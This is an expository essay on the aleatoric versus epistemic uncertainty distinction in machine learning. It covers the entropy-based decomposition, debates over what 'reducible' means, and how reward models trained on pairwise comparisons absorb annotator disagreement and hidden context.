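# Where the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down in AI alignment

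## The two kinds of uncertainty and the formula that separates them

Machine-learning researchers usually divide the uncertainty in a prediction into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. They attribute aleatoric uncertainty to chance or variability in the outcome, and usually describe it as irreducible. They attribute epistemic uncertainty to the predictor's lack of knowledge, which more data should reduce. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have adopted the distinction to decide when to collect more data, when to distrust a model, and when a system should stop and ask a human.

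Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and a second fair coin has already landed under a cup. An observer should give heads a probability of one half for both. Lifting the cup would reveal the second result, but the first coin has no result yet, and even a perfect description of it would not improve the prediction unless the observer could also track every force on it in flight. "Aleatoric" is meant to describe uncertainty about the first coin, and "epistemic" uncertainty about the second. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) draws the same contrast using the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili would also give each answer a probability of one half, but could resolve the uncertainty with a dictionary.

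Most predictions involve both kinds of uncertainty. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a coin with unknown bias. Past tosses can reveal the bias, but the next toss is uncertain even when the bias is known. A weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from limited records. The percentage alone does not show how sure the forecaster is of it.

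### From a set of models to two numbers

A *predictive distribution* is a list of the possible outcomes for a given input, with a probability for each. An ordinary neural network trained to classify images produces one such list per image, but this doesn't show how different the list might have been if training had gone slightly differently. The usual remedy is to keep many models that all fit the training data reasonably well. In Bayesian statistics, each model has a weight that reflects how plausible it is given the data, and the weights together form the *posterior*. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that exact posteriors can be computed only for the simplest networks. Engineers often use an *ensemble* instead, which is a handful of separately trained networks that count equally. Either way, the system's prediction is the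 average of its members' predictions.

Averaging the models' predictions removes the information needed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one observer knows for certain that a coin is fair, and another knows nothing about it and treats every possible bias as equally plausible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the average probability of heads is one half for both observers, though the statistician Ronald Fisher had already insisted that these are quite different states of knowledge. To tell them apart, one has to look at how the models are spread out before averaging.

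The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which describes how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. Eight equally likely outcomes have three bits.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, build the split in steps. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction and treat it as the total uncertainty. Next they suppose that one particular model is the right one and compute the entropy of its prediction alone. They repeat this for every model and average the results. This average is the doubt that would remain, on the models' own account, if somebody revealed which of them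 was correct, and it serves as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is whatever is left over:

**total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information between outcome and model**

For an outcome y and a model m, H(y) = Eₘ[H(y | m)] + I(y; m), where Eₘ is the average over models and I(y; m) is the mutual information between y and m. *Mutual information* is how much learning one unknown quantity would lower the entropy of another, on average. It is never negative, and here it is zero exactly when all the models make the same prediction.

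Two ensembles of two models each show what the formula does. In the first, both models give heads a probability of 0.5. In the second, one model gives heads a probability of 0 and the other gives it 1. The table adds a case in between.

| Probability of heads from each model | Averaged prediction | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy: aleatoric | Mutual information: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
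| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These ensembles have the same average prediction, but uncertainty counts as epistemic only to the extent that the models disagree. When both models predict 0.5, learning which one is right would not change the prediction, so the whole bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. When one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, each model is certain, and learning which one is right would settle the outcome, so the whole bit counts as epistemic.

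For the observer who treats every bias as equally plausible, the total is one bit and the average entropy is about 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 as epistemic. Complete ignorance about the coin thus scores far lower than the belief that it is either two-headed or two-tailed. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses a belief split between 0 and 1 to show how far definitions diverge. Researchers who equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement put it at the maximum, while those who go by how many models remain plausible put it close to the minimum, since only two are left. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes the entropy formula as the most widely used decomposition and lists its low score for complete ignorance among the objections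 to it.

The score is easier to defend as a measure of how much one more observation is expected to reveal about which model is right. One toss is enough to tell a two-headed coin from a two-tailed one, but if nothing is known about a coin's bias, one toss is expected to reveal only 0.28 bits about it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues for roughly this reading. It points out that with finite data, the two terms are only estimates of the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave and the uncertainty it would remove, though people often treat them as the quantities themselves. These estimates are computed from the model's current beliefs and can be badly wrong. In the paper's simulations, the mutual-information term tracked the gain from the next observation more closely than the long-run gain.

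### What the split is for

If a system must answer at once, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, because it should make the same bet at a probability of one half whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this, and say the distinction is useful when the system can decline to answer, wait or gather more information.

The mathematics is best suited to choosing which data to label. Labels cost money, and a learner that picks its own questions can get by with fewer. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed requesting the label of the input with the highest mutual information, a rule called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The aim, which goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, is to pick the question whose answer will most narrow the set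 of plausible models. Computing this directly means updating the models for every candidate question and every possible answer. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can instead be computed from the predictions alone, as total entropy minus average entropy. BALD therefore favours inputs on which the averaged prediction is unsure while the individual models are confident and contradict each other. A rule based on total entropy could keep requesting labels in regions where the data are noisy. The paper also extended the method to preference learning, in which each label records which of two items a person prefers.

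How much the separation adds over plain uncertainty depends on the data. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits, starting from 20 labelled images and adding ten at a time. Reaching 5% error took 335 acquired images with BALD, 355 with total entropy, 295 with a still simpler measure of low confidence, and 835 with random choice. The separation made little difference here, probably because most handwritten digits are legible and so there is little noise to separate out.

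Depeweg and colleagues tested artificial problems with more complicated noise. On two of them, choosing by the epistemic part clearly beat choosing by the total. In a simulated physical system with irregular randomness, for example, the epistemic rule scored 1.18 on fresh data after 150 rounds, and the total rule scored 0.57 (higher is better). Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps when noise and ignorance are high in different places, but on a third problem the total and the epistemic part rose and fell together, so the two rules did equally well.

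The other common uses of epistemic uncertainty treat a high value as a warning. Besides active learning, *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists selective prediction, where a model abstains when its uncertainty is too high, and the detection of inputs unlike the training data. Handing a decision to a person is similar to abstaining. Gillis and Trappenberg open their survey with this case. People may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives them the chance to step in.

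Much of the confidence in such alarms goes back to *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). Kendall and Gal trained networks to estimate distances in photographs and measured both kinds of uncertainty as variances, which split in the same additive way as entropy. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 with a quarter of the training set to 4.38 with half and 2.78 with all of it, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they gave the fully trained network indoor scenes from a different dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly moved. These results fit the definitions, and Kendall and Gal concluded that safety-critical systems need the epistemic measure to detect situations they have never met. But in a second experiment, with networks that labelled the objects in street scenes, the aleatoric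 measure more than doubled on indoor images as well, an early hint that the two kinds may be hard to tell apart in practice.

### Where the terms came from

The distinction is much older than machine learning. "Aleatory" comes from *alea*, the Latin for a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the pair to two meanings of "probability" that the philosopher Ian Hacking set out in 1975, the stable frequency of an event and a degree of belief. Engineers who assess risk later applied the two terms to models of physical systems. Stephen Hora in 1996, and Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen in 2009, treated total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatory and an epistemic part. The title of the 2009 paper, published in the journal *Structural Safety*, asks whether the difference matters.

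Machine learning researchers took up the terms in the 2010s. Robin Senge and colleagues applied them to medical decisions in 2014. The terms spread widely after Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis and his 2017 paper with Alex Kendall. The survey by Hüllermeier and Waegeman gave the field a common reference.

Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of uncertainty. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that probability exists only in people's heads, and *It's all in your head* (2026) follows him in describing even the randomness of a coin toss as personal uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg keep the formula but call the split a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the models and input features an engineer chooses. For the same reason, people disagree about what counts as "reducible".

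### Four settings

Alignment research relies on this distinction in its work on reward models, out-of-distribution inputs, agents and evaluations. A *reward model* is trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's outputs, and developers use its scores to train that system. An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike the inputs a model was trained on. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in steps and can act along the way, for instance by running a search or asking its user a question. An *evaluation* is a test that scores a system's answers, often against an answer key.

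The covered coin shows why the formula may not be enough in any of these settings. If an ensemble is trained on the results of ten thousand covered coins, with no information about any single coin, every member will predict 0.5 for the next one. The mutual information is then zero, so the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, the supposedly irreducible kind, even though anyone in the room could lift the cup and see the coin. A system that relied on this label would stop looking for more information. In each setting, the practical question is therefore whether the system can use the label to decide what to do next.

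## What "reducible" leaves unsaid

Calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible" leaves out who would get the further information and from where. Someone at the table can resolve the uncertainty about the covered coin by looking at it, but an analyst who has only a file of past results can't.

### Labels as a modeler's choice

Structural safety engineers noticed the omission early. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Colleagues can then use the labels to see which uncertainties somebody intends to work on, and the labels can change during a project. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof et al., ICLR Blogposts, 2025) retells the argument. An uncertainty may count as epistemic while an engineer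 is collecting information, aleatory once she decides to stop, and epistemic again if she thinks of something else to find out.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum. A forecaster wants to know where the pendulum will be in ten seconds but is unsure of its starting angle. If she treats that angle as a fixed quantity measured by a poor sensor, her uncertainty is epistemic, and a better sensor would reduce it. If someone releases the pendulum by hand, slightly differently each time, the forecaster may treat the angle as a random draw, which makes her uncertainty aleatoric. But she could also use a sensor to measure the angle at each release, so calling it random reflects her decision not to measure it.

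In machine learning, choosing the input features implicitly makes the same decision. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a method for jointly calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that more examples of the same sort cannot lower aleatoric uncertainty but measuring an additional feature can. Suppose every record in the coin file gains a blurred photograph of the coin, from which one can identify the face correctly nine times in ten. Even a perfect predictor's uncertainty was one bit before and is now 0.47 bits, although the coins have not changed. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary between the two kinds as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

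*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "irreducible". A die roll is random only in models that omit the microscopic details that determine its outcome. In fundamental physics, some randomness is part of the theory itself, and better instruments would not remove it. The entropy formula treats both alike, so a high aleatoric score does not show whether the randomness comes from nature or from what the modeler left out.

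Textbook definitions sound less relative than this. *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, a set of lecture slides by Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), describes aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the process that generates the data, p(y | x), which is the true probability of each outcome y given the input x. This probability is a fact once x is fixed, but the modeler has to choose x before the definition applies.

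### Definitions that contradict each other

Researchers have left the choice unstated and settled on definitions that cannot all be right. The ICLR Blogposts essay lists nine schools of thought. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the plausible models disagree reach a different answer for the coin that must be either two-headed or two-tailed than those who count the plausible models. The second group can appeal to axioms that Lisa Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which epistemic uncertainty must shrink as the set of plausible models shrinks. Other researchers measure how much training data lies near the input, so they cannot answer the coin example without knowing how much data there was.

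The two schools conflict only because they use the same name for two different, useful quantities. Someone deciding whether to toss once more should look at the disagreement, while someone asking how much of the original ignorance is left might reasonably prefer the count.

The error of a model that is too simple causes more trouble, because here the disagreement is over what "irreducible" means. The essay's example is a linear model applied to a process that isn't linear. A small version has three equally common inputs, 0, 5 and 10. The outcome is always 1 at the middle input and always 0 at the other two, so there is no noise. An engineer models the probability of a 1 as a straight line, and the best fit is flat, at one third. With unlimited data, every plausible model settles on that line, so they agree and the mutual information is zero. The formula then gives 0.92 bits of aleatoric uncertainty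 for an outcome that the input completely determines.

Some researchers accept this result. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in the chosen class, and more data cannot make a straight line fit a curve. The result also follows from an axiom some of them adopt, that all epistemic uncertainty must vanish as the sample grows without limit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman object that switching to a richer class of models also reduces uncertainty, which would make the error epistemic. Jiménez and Jürgens (2025) agree. They count a better model specification and a different learning algorithm, along with more data, as ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

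Another option is to give such errors their own category. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses "ontological" for uncertainty about whether the variables, the categories and the class of models are adequate. Sale and colleagues call it structural uncertainty and classify it as epistemic, but they add that nobody can resolve it "from inside any single model, nor with additional data". Wherever researchers put the error, the other category changes too, because many methods compute epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

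### A hidden bit that training data cannot reveal

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves, with an example small enough to check by hand, that the standard measure and the standard definition can pick out different things even in a well-specified problem.

Suppose an input X is either 0 or 1, and a single fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J. When X = 0, each label is a new coin toss, independent of J. When X = 1, the label is always J. The system trains only on examples where X = 0 and has to predict the label when X = 1.

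The system has these rules but not the value of J, so it gives each label a probability of one half, and the total entropy is one bit. Given J, the label is certain, so the average entropy of the individual models is zero. The whole bit is therefore mutual information, or epistemic uncertainty. Training data cannot reduce it, because the labels at X = 0 do not depend on J, but a single label from X = 1 would remove it.

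| What the system has seen | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A million labels at X = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One label at X = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is close to the covered coin, with J as the face under the cup and X = 0 as the tosses of other coins. Yet an ensemble trained on the frequencies of heads assigned that bit to the aleatoric part, because none of its members had a variable for the face of this particular coin. Young's system has such a variable, and the same formula assigns the bit to the epistemic part. There is no arithmetical mistake in either calculation. (Young also shows that an ensemble of well-trained networks would report almost no epistemic uncertainty in this problem, since every network learns to predict one half.)

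The theorem shows that no way of classifying uncertainty can satisfy two commitments at once. The first is that epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term. The second is that epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data, or in the words of Kendall and Gal that Young quotes, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In the example, the measure counts the whole bit as epistemic and none of it as aleatoric. But the bit never vanishes, so under the second commitment it cannot be epistemic and, with only two categories, would have to be aleatoric.

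An obvious reply is that "reducible" was always meant loosely, as reducible in principle by some data or other. Young accepts the reply and points out its price, which is that one must now say which data. For this Young introduces the *acquisition class*, the set of plans for gathering further observations that one is willing to consider. A plan may adapt to what it has already turned up, and doing nothing is always among the options. The irreducible epistemic uncertainty, relative to a class A, is the lowest level to which any plan in A could bring the mutual-information term, with any budget:

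**EU(A) = lowest value, over plans a in A and budgets k, of E[ I(J; Y | data so far, k observations from plan a) ]**

Here Y is the label to be predicted and E is an average over possible observations. Allowing more plans can lower this value but never raise it. Textbook definitions implicitly assume one class of plans, which is to collect unlimited further examples from the same source as the training data.

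Making the class explicit turns the two categories into three. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when J is known. *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data of the same kind. *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty can be removed only with data from a different source. The hidden bit is entirely mechanism-reducible. In a noisier version of the example, the label at X = 1 matches J only nine times in ten. The one bit of total uncertainty then splits into 0.47 bits of aleatoric and 0.53 bits of mechanism-reducible uncertainty. A single label at X = 1 no longer determines J, but by Young's bounds, less than 0.01 of the 0.53 bits remains after ten such labels.

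Because training data with no examples from X = 1 may seem artificial, Young lets a small fraction come from there. The uncertainty is then strictly sample-reducible, but the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. If one training example in a million comes from X = 1 and the labels there are noiseless, a hundred thousand examples leave an expected 0.9 bits of uncertainty, and a million leave 0.37. For any realistic number of training examples, it may matter little whether the relevant cases are absent or just very rare.

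Observations can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups, and someone wants to predict coin B. At first, looking at coin A would not help, so the uncertainty about B is aleatoric relative to A. Then a bystander who has seen both coins reports that they match. B is still as hard to predict as before, but looking at A would now settle it, and the mutual information between A and B has risen from zero to one bit. The uncertainty about B has become epistemic because the report provided a new way to find out about B. Young uses an abstract version of this case to show that data can create epistemic uncertainty as well as remove it.

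Young credits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, among others, with the point that reducibility is relative, and adds the proof and an argument about practice. Few researchers would defend the strict definition, but Young finds it built into their tools. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more data from the usual source. Researchers validate their estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates fall as the dataset grows, as Kendall and Gal did with photographs. At least one popular estimator has this fall written into its formula.

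This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The active-learning rule BALD would work well in Young's example if it could query X = 1, where its score is one bit, instead of X = 0, where its score is zero. The waste occurs when a system can only collect more of the kind of data it already has. Young's experiments all use synthetic problems, so they don't show how common that situation is in deployed systems.

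### Uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further and recommends giving up the two categories, arguing that the two terms have been used for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the entropy a model would still have after unlimited data, the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the average entropy of the current models. These can differ widely. In the straight-line example, the data have no randomness given the input, but the model's entropy stays at 0.92 bits however much data it gets.

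The proposed replacement starts from a decision. Someone must choose an action a without knowing a quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) states how bad each action turns out to be for each value of z. Given beliefs p about z, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. The uncertainty in those beliefs is defined as the loss one still expects after choosing it:

**h[p] = minimum over actions a of E[ ℓ(a, z) ]**

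Variance and entropy, the familiar measures of uncertainty, follow from particular losses. Suppose the action is to name a number a, and the loss is the squared error. The expected loss is E[(a − z)²] = Var(z) + (a − mean of z)². The second term is zero when a is the mean, leaving the variance. Now suppose the action is to announce a probability distribution a, and the loss is −log a(z), which is large when a gave the outcome a low probability. The expected loss is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a is from p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when a equals p. So the best policy is to announce one's actual beliefs, and the expected loss is then their entropy.

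The choice between variance and entropy thus depends on what the prediction is for. The table also includes the case in which the predictor must name heads or tails and incurs a loss of 1 if wrong. Heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

| Penalty | Best action | Uncertainty that remains | Heads at 50% | Heads at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Name the mean | Variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Log loss, in bits | Announce the true beliefs | Entropy | 1 | 0.47 |
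| 1 for a wrong guess | Name the likelier face | Chance of error | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The blurred photograph of the covered coin moves the observer from the 50% column to the 90% column, or to its mirror image for tails. It removes 64% of the uncertainty under squared error, 53% under log loss and 80% if only guessing right counts. A clue can also reduce uncertainty under one loss but not another. Suppose a clue will shift the probability of heads from 70% to either 60% or 80%, with equal probability. The entropy falls a little on average, but the best guess is heads in every case and the expected error rate stays at 30%, so the clue doesn't help someone who only has to guess.

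Reducibility gets the same treatment. Start with beliefs pₙ after n observations, and let a policy π determine how to gather m more. The reducible uncertainty is the expected fall in h:

**expected reduction(π, m) = h[pₙ] − E[ h[pₙ₊ₘ] ]**

Letting m grow without limit splits the total into a reducible and an irreducible part, provided we specify a loss, a method of learning from data, and a policy for collecting it. Much of the earlier trouble came from leaving one of these out. For the covered coin, the expected reduction is zero if the policy is to collect more records of other coins, but the whole bit if the policy is to lift the cup. The straight line's error is irreducible for a learning method that fits only straight lines, but reducible for one that fits curves. The bystander's report about the matching coins has no value alone, since B remains a fifty-fifty guess, but a policy that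 follows it with a look at A removes all uncertainty about B.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* also identifies conditions under which one can call uncertainty reducible without saying how anyone would reduce it. If the model is well specified, the updating is exactly Bayesian and the data densely cover the whole range of inputs, the policy makes no difference in the long run. Young's example violates the last condition, and the straight line violates the first. The paper describes these conditions as very strict, because any error in the model or the updating makes the result depend on the policy again.

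One problem with this approach is that the loss can be hard to specify. Nobody has infinite data, so the paper advises putting less weight on the split and estimating the reduction from a specific number of new observations. Even that estimate requires the model to simulate the observations it might receive, and the simulation can be wrong. The mathematics also ranks only the policies that someone has listed. In the covered coin example, a system can work out the value of lifting the cup only if its designers have told it that the cup can be lifted and given it some idea of what it might find.

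### The case for keeping the distinction

Some of the researchers who know these problems best still think the distinction is worth keeping. *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*, a May 2026 preprint by Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Eyke Hüllermeier, defends it. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026), which Kotelevskii and Panov also co-wrote, reports the preprint's central claim that the distinction depends on the information available in a given setting, such as which features the model receives and whether a user can clarify an ambiguous prompt. On this view, the labels are supposed to change with the setting, so critics who show that they do have not found a flaw in the distinction.

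A distinction can be relative to a setting without being arbitrary. Once the input is fixed, no predictor restricted to it can get below a certain expected loss, however large the network or long the training. This minimum, the *Bayes risk*, depends on the world and the input but not on the predictor. Vashurin and colleagues treat it as the aleatoric part and any additional loss from a particular model as the epistemic part. They call the epistemic part reducible, meaning that one could improve the predictor while keeping the input information the same. For the analyst with the file of coin results, the aleatoric label is correct and useful, because it means she can stop collecting records.

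It also resolves the defenders' problem with the straight line. That model has a loss of 0.92 bits where the Bayes risk is zero, so its whole loss is epistemic, whatever the value of the mutual-information term. The formula commonly used to compute the distinction can fail to match it, so one can defend the distinction without defending the formula. Sale and Hüllermeier helped write Wimmer's 2023 paper criticizing the formula.

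Sale and colleagues find the distinction most valuable in control, where a system acts on the thing it is trying to predict. An engineer who does not know how strongly friction slows a pendulum can find out by pushing it and watching, but this won't help her predict the next random gust of air. If she combined both uncertainties into a single number, she would not know whether to experiment or to build in a margin of safety.

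The critics dispute less of this than their papers' titles suggest. Kirchhof and his co-authors say in their ICLR Blogposts essay that they don't want to abolish the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and only ask that anyone who uses one define exactly what they mean. The LessWrong essay *aleatoric uncertainty is a skill issue* argues that people determine where the noise floor is, but agrees that separating noise from what more training data could teach is useful when building a network. Young keeps the aleatoric category and divides the epistemic one. Even *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* grants that splitting uncertainty into these two kinds is clearly useful in the search for new data, though it wants the field to adopt a different framework.

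Defenders of the distinction concede at least as much. Sale and colleagues write that a source of uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic only relative to the assumptions and the modeling setup. They also discuss systems in which no available measurement carries information about some part of the state. Uncertainty about that part persists "regardless of measurement effort", yet they still call it epistemic. Young's hidden bit is an example as long as every measurement is taken at X = 0. The theorem therefore does little to undermine their version of the distinction, which never required epistemic uncertainty to vanish with more data. It does count against assuming that uncertainty labeled "epistemic" on a dashboard will shrink with more examples of the same kind.

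Defenders and critics of the distinction agree that the labels are relative to a setting, but they still dispute whether people will remember to state it. The defenders' best argument is that a careful user can always do so. The critics can point to a decade of papers and tools in which even experts often did not. Given the conflicting definitions, the critics seem to be right on this point.

Even when the setting is stated, people may label the same uncertainty differently. Suppose the correct answer to a request depends on a fact that only the user knows. Vashurin and colleagues hold the input fixed, so they count uncertainty about that fact as aleatoric until the user supplies it. If the model has a variable for the fact, the same uncertainty is epistemic and mechanism-reducible under Young's definitions. In both cases, the user could remove the uncertainty by answering one question.

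## How reward models absorb disagreement among annotators

In reward modeling, developers often lack information about the people whose judgments trained the model. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the other 30% may have misread the question, or they may want something different from an answer. A developer could find out by asking them. The usual training method instead turns the split into a single number, which is the same in both cases.

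### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with a prompt and two responses, usually from a language model. An annotator reads both and picks the better one. After collecting thousands of such choices, developers fit a function r that assigns each response one number, its reward. They connect rewards to choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

**P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)**

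Equal rewards predict a 50/50 split, a margin of 0.85 between the two rewards predicts 70/30, and a margin of 2.2 predicts 90/10. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Only margins matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, or have it write several and keep the highest-scoring one.

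Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B. If the reward model scores A above B by a margin m, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(m) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(m)). This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7, so the fitted margin is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Very different groups of annotators could produce the same margin. Everyone might prefer A but choose B by mistake 30% of the time. Alternatively, 70% might firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, or 40% might prefer A while the other 60% see no difference and pick at random.

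*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) spells out the assumption that makes indifferent annotators look like divided ones in the Bradley-Terry model. The model assumes that an annotator values each response at its shared reward plus a random term, and picks the one she values more. The random terms always come from the same standard Gumbel distribution, whatever the prompt, response or annotator. Because the spread of this noise is fixed, the model can represent more disagreement only by shrinking the difference between the two rewards. A difference near zero may mean that nobody can tell the responses apart, or that people feel strongly about them in opposite directions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the dependence on fixed noise explicit in another way, by deriving the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case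 of a model in which rewards have distributions.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, states the assumption in terms of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes only from the annotator's choice, which the formula treats as the toss of a weighted coin. The reward is a deterministic function, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic and comes from having too few comparisons. The methods it compares, such as ensembles, put an interval around each reward. As more annotators compare A and B and split 70/30, the interval around the margin narrows around 0.85. Every member of the ensemble then predicts a 70% chance that an annotator will choose A, and the entropy formula gives 0.88 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble therefore represents the annotators as having a mild preference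 for A, even if 70% of them would always choose A and the other 30% would always choose B.

Treating disagreement as random variation around a shared preference is reasonable when the disagreement comes from mistakes. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that this approach fails when a question has more than one valid answer. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants judged whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and three judges. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each had the approval of two or more judges, and a method that keeps only one response per prompt would discard the rest of these approved responses.

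That figure needs to be compared with chance. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The count still shows that picking one winner discards answers most judges accept. The study relies on the judges' written reasons to show that they differed for cultural reasons, because the count cannot show this.

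### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when annotators want different things. It defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion she was applying, her momentary slips, or even the day of the week if it affects her preferences.

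Their illustration is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The majority benefits slightly, but the students who need the grant to afford college are much worse off. The model never receives the students' incomes, so it can't learn that the information's value depends on them.

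Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of value from getting response A instead of response B, and 30% lose 5. If everyone chooses what is better for them, A wins 70% of comparisons and gets a reward 0.85 higher than B's. But the average effect of choosing A is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B is better on average. If the minority lost only 1 unit, A would be better on average by 0.4, yet the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

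They show that with more than two responses, the standard method ranks by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. The theorem assumes that developers choose the pairs uniformly at random and have unlimited data. Borda count can pick a different winner from average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. Suppose two groups of annotators value three responses as follows.

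| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of annotators | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of annotators | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted reward, with A set to 0 | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

Response A has the highest average value, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C every time, which raises B's Borda count above A's. The fitted rewards therefore predict that 58% of annotators will choose B over A, but 60% choose A. If the developers had left out C, which no annotator ranks first, A's fitted reward would have been 0.41 higher than B's.

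Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the larger group pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda counts would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A, the group's favorite, would win.

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches average utility if the noise from hidden context is independent and identically distributed across responses, and its distribution meets a mild condition. Simple slips of attention may come close to meeting these requirements. Information about the Pell Grant does not meet them, because its value varies with income much more than the value of most other content does. Average utility is also open to dispute as a standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a minority with extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a Borda count would limit that minority's weight.

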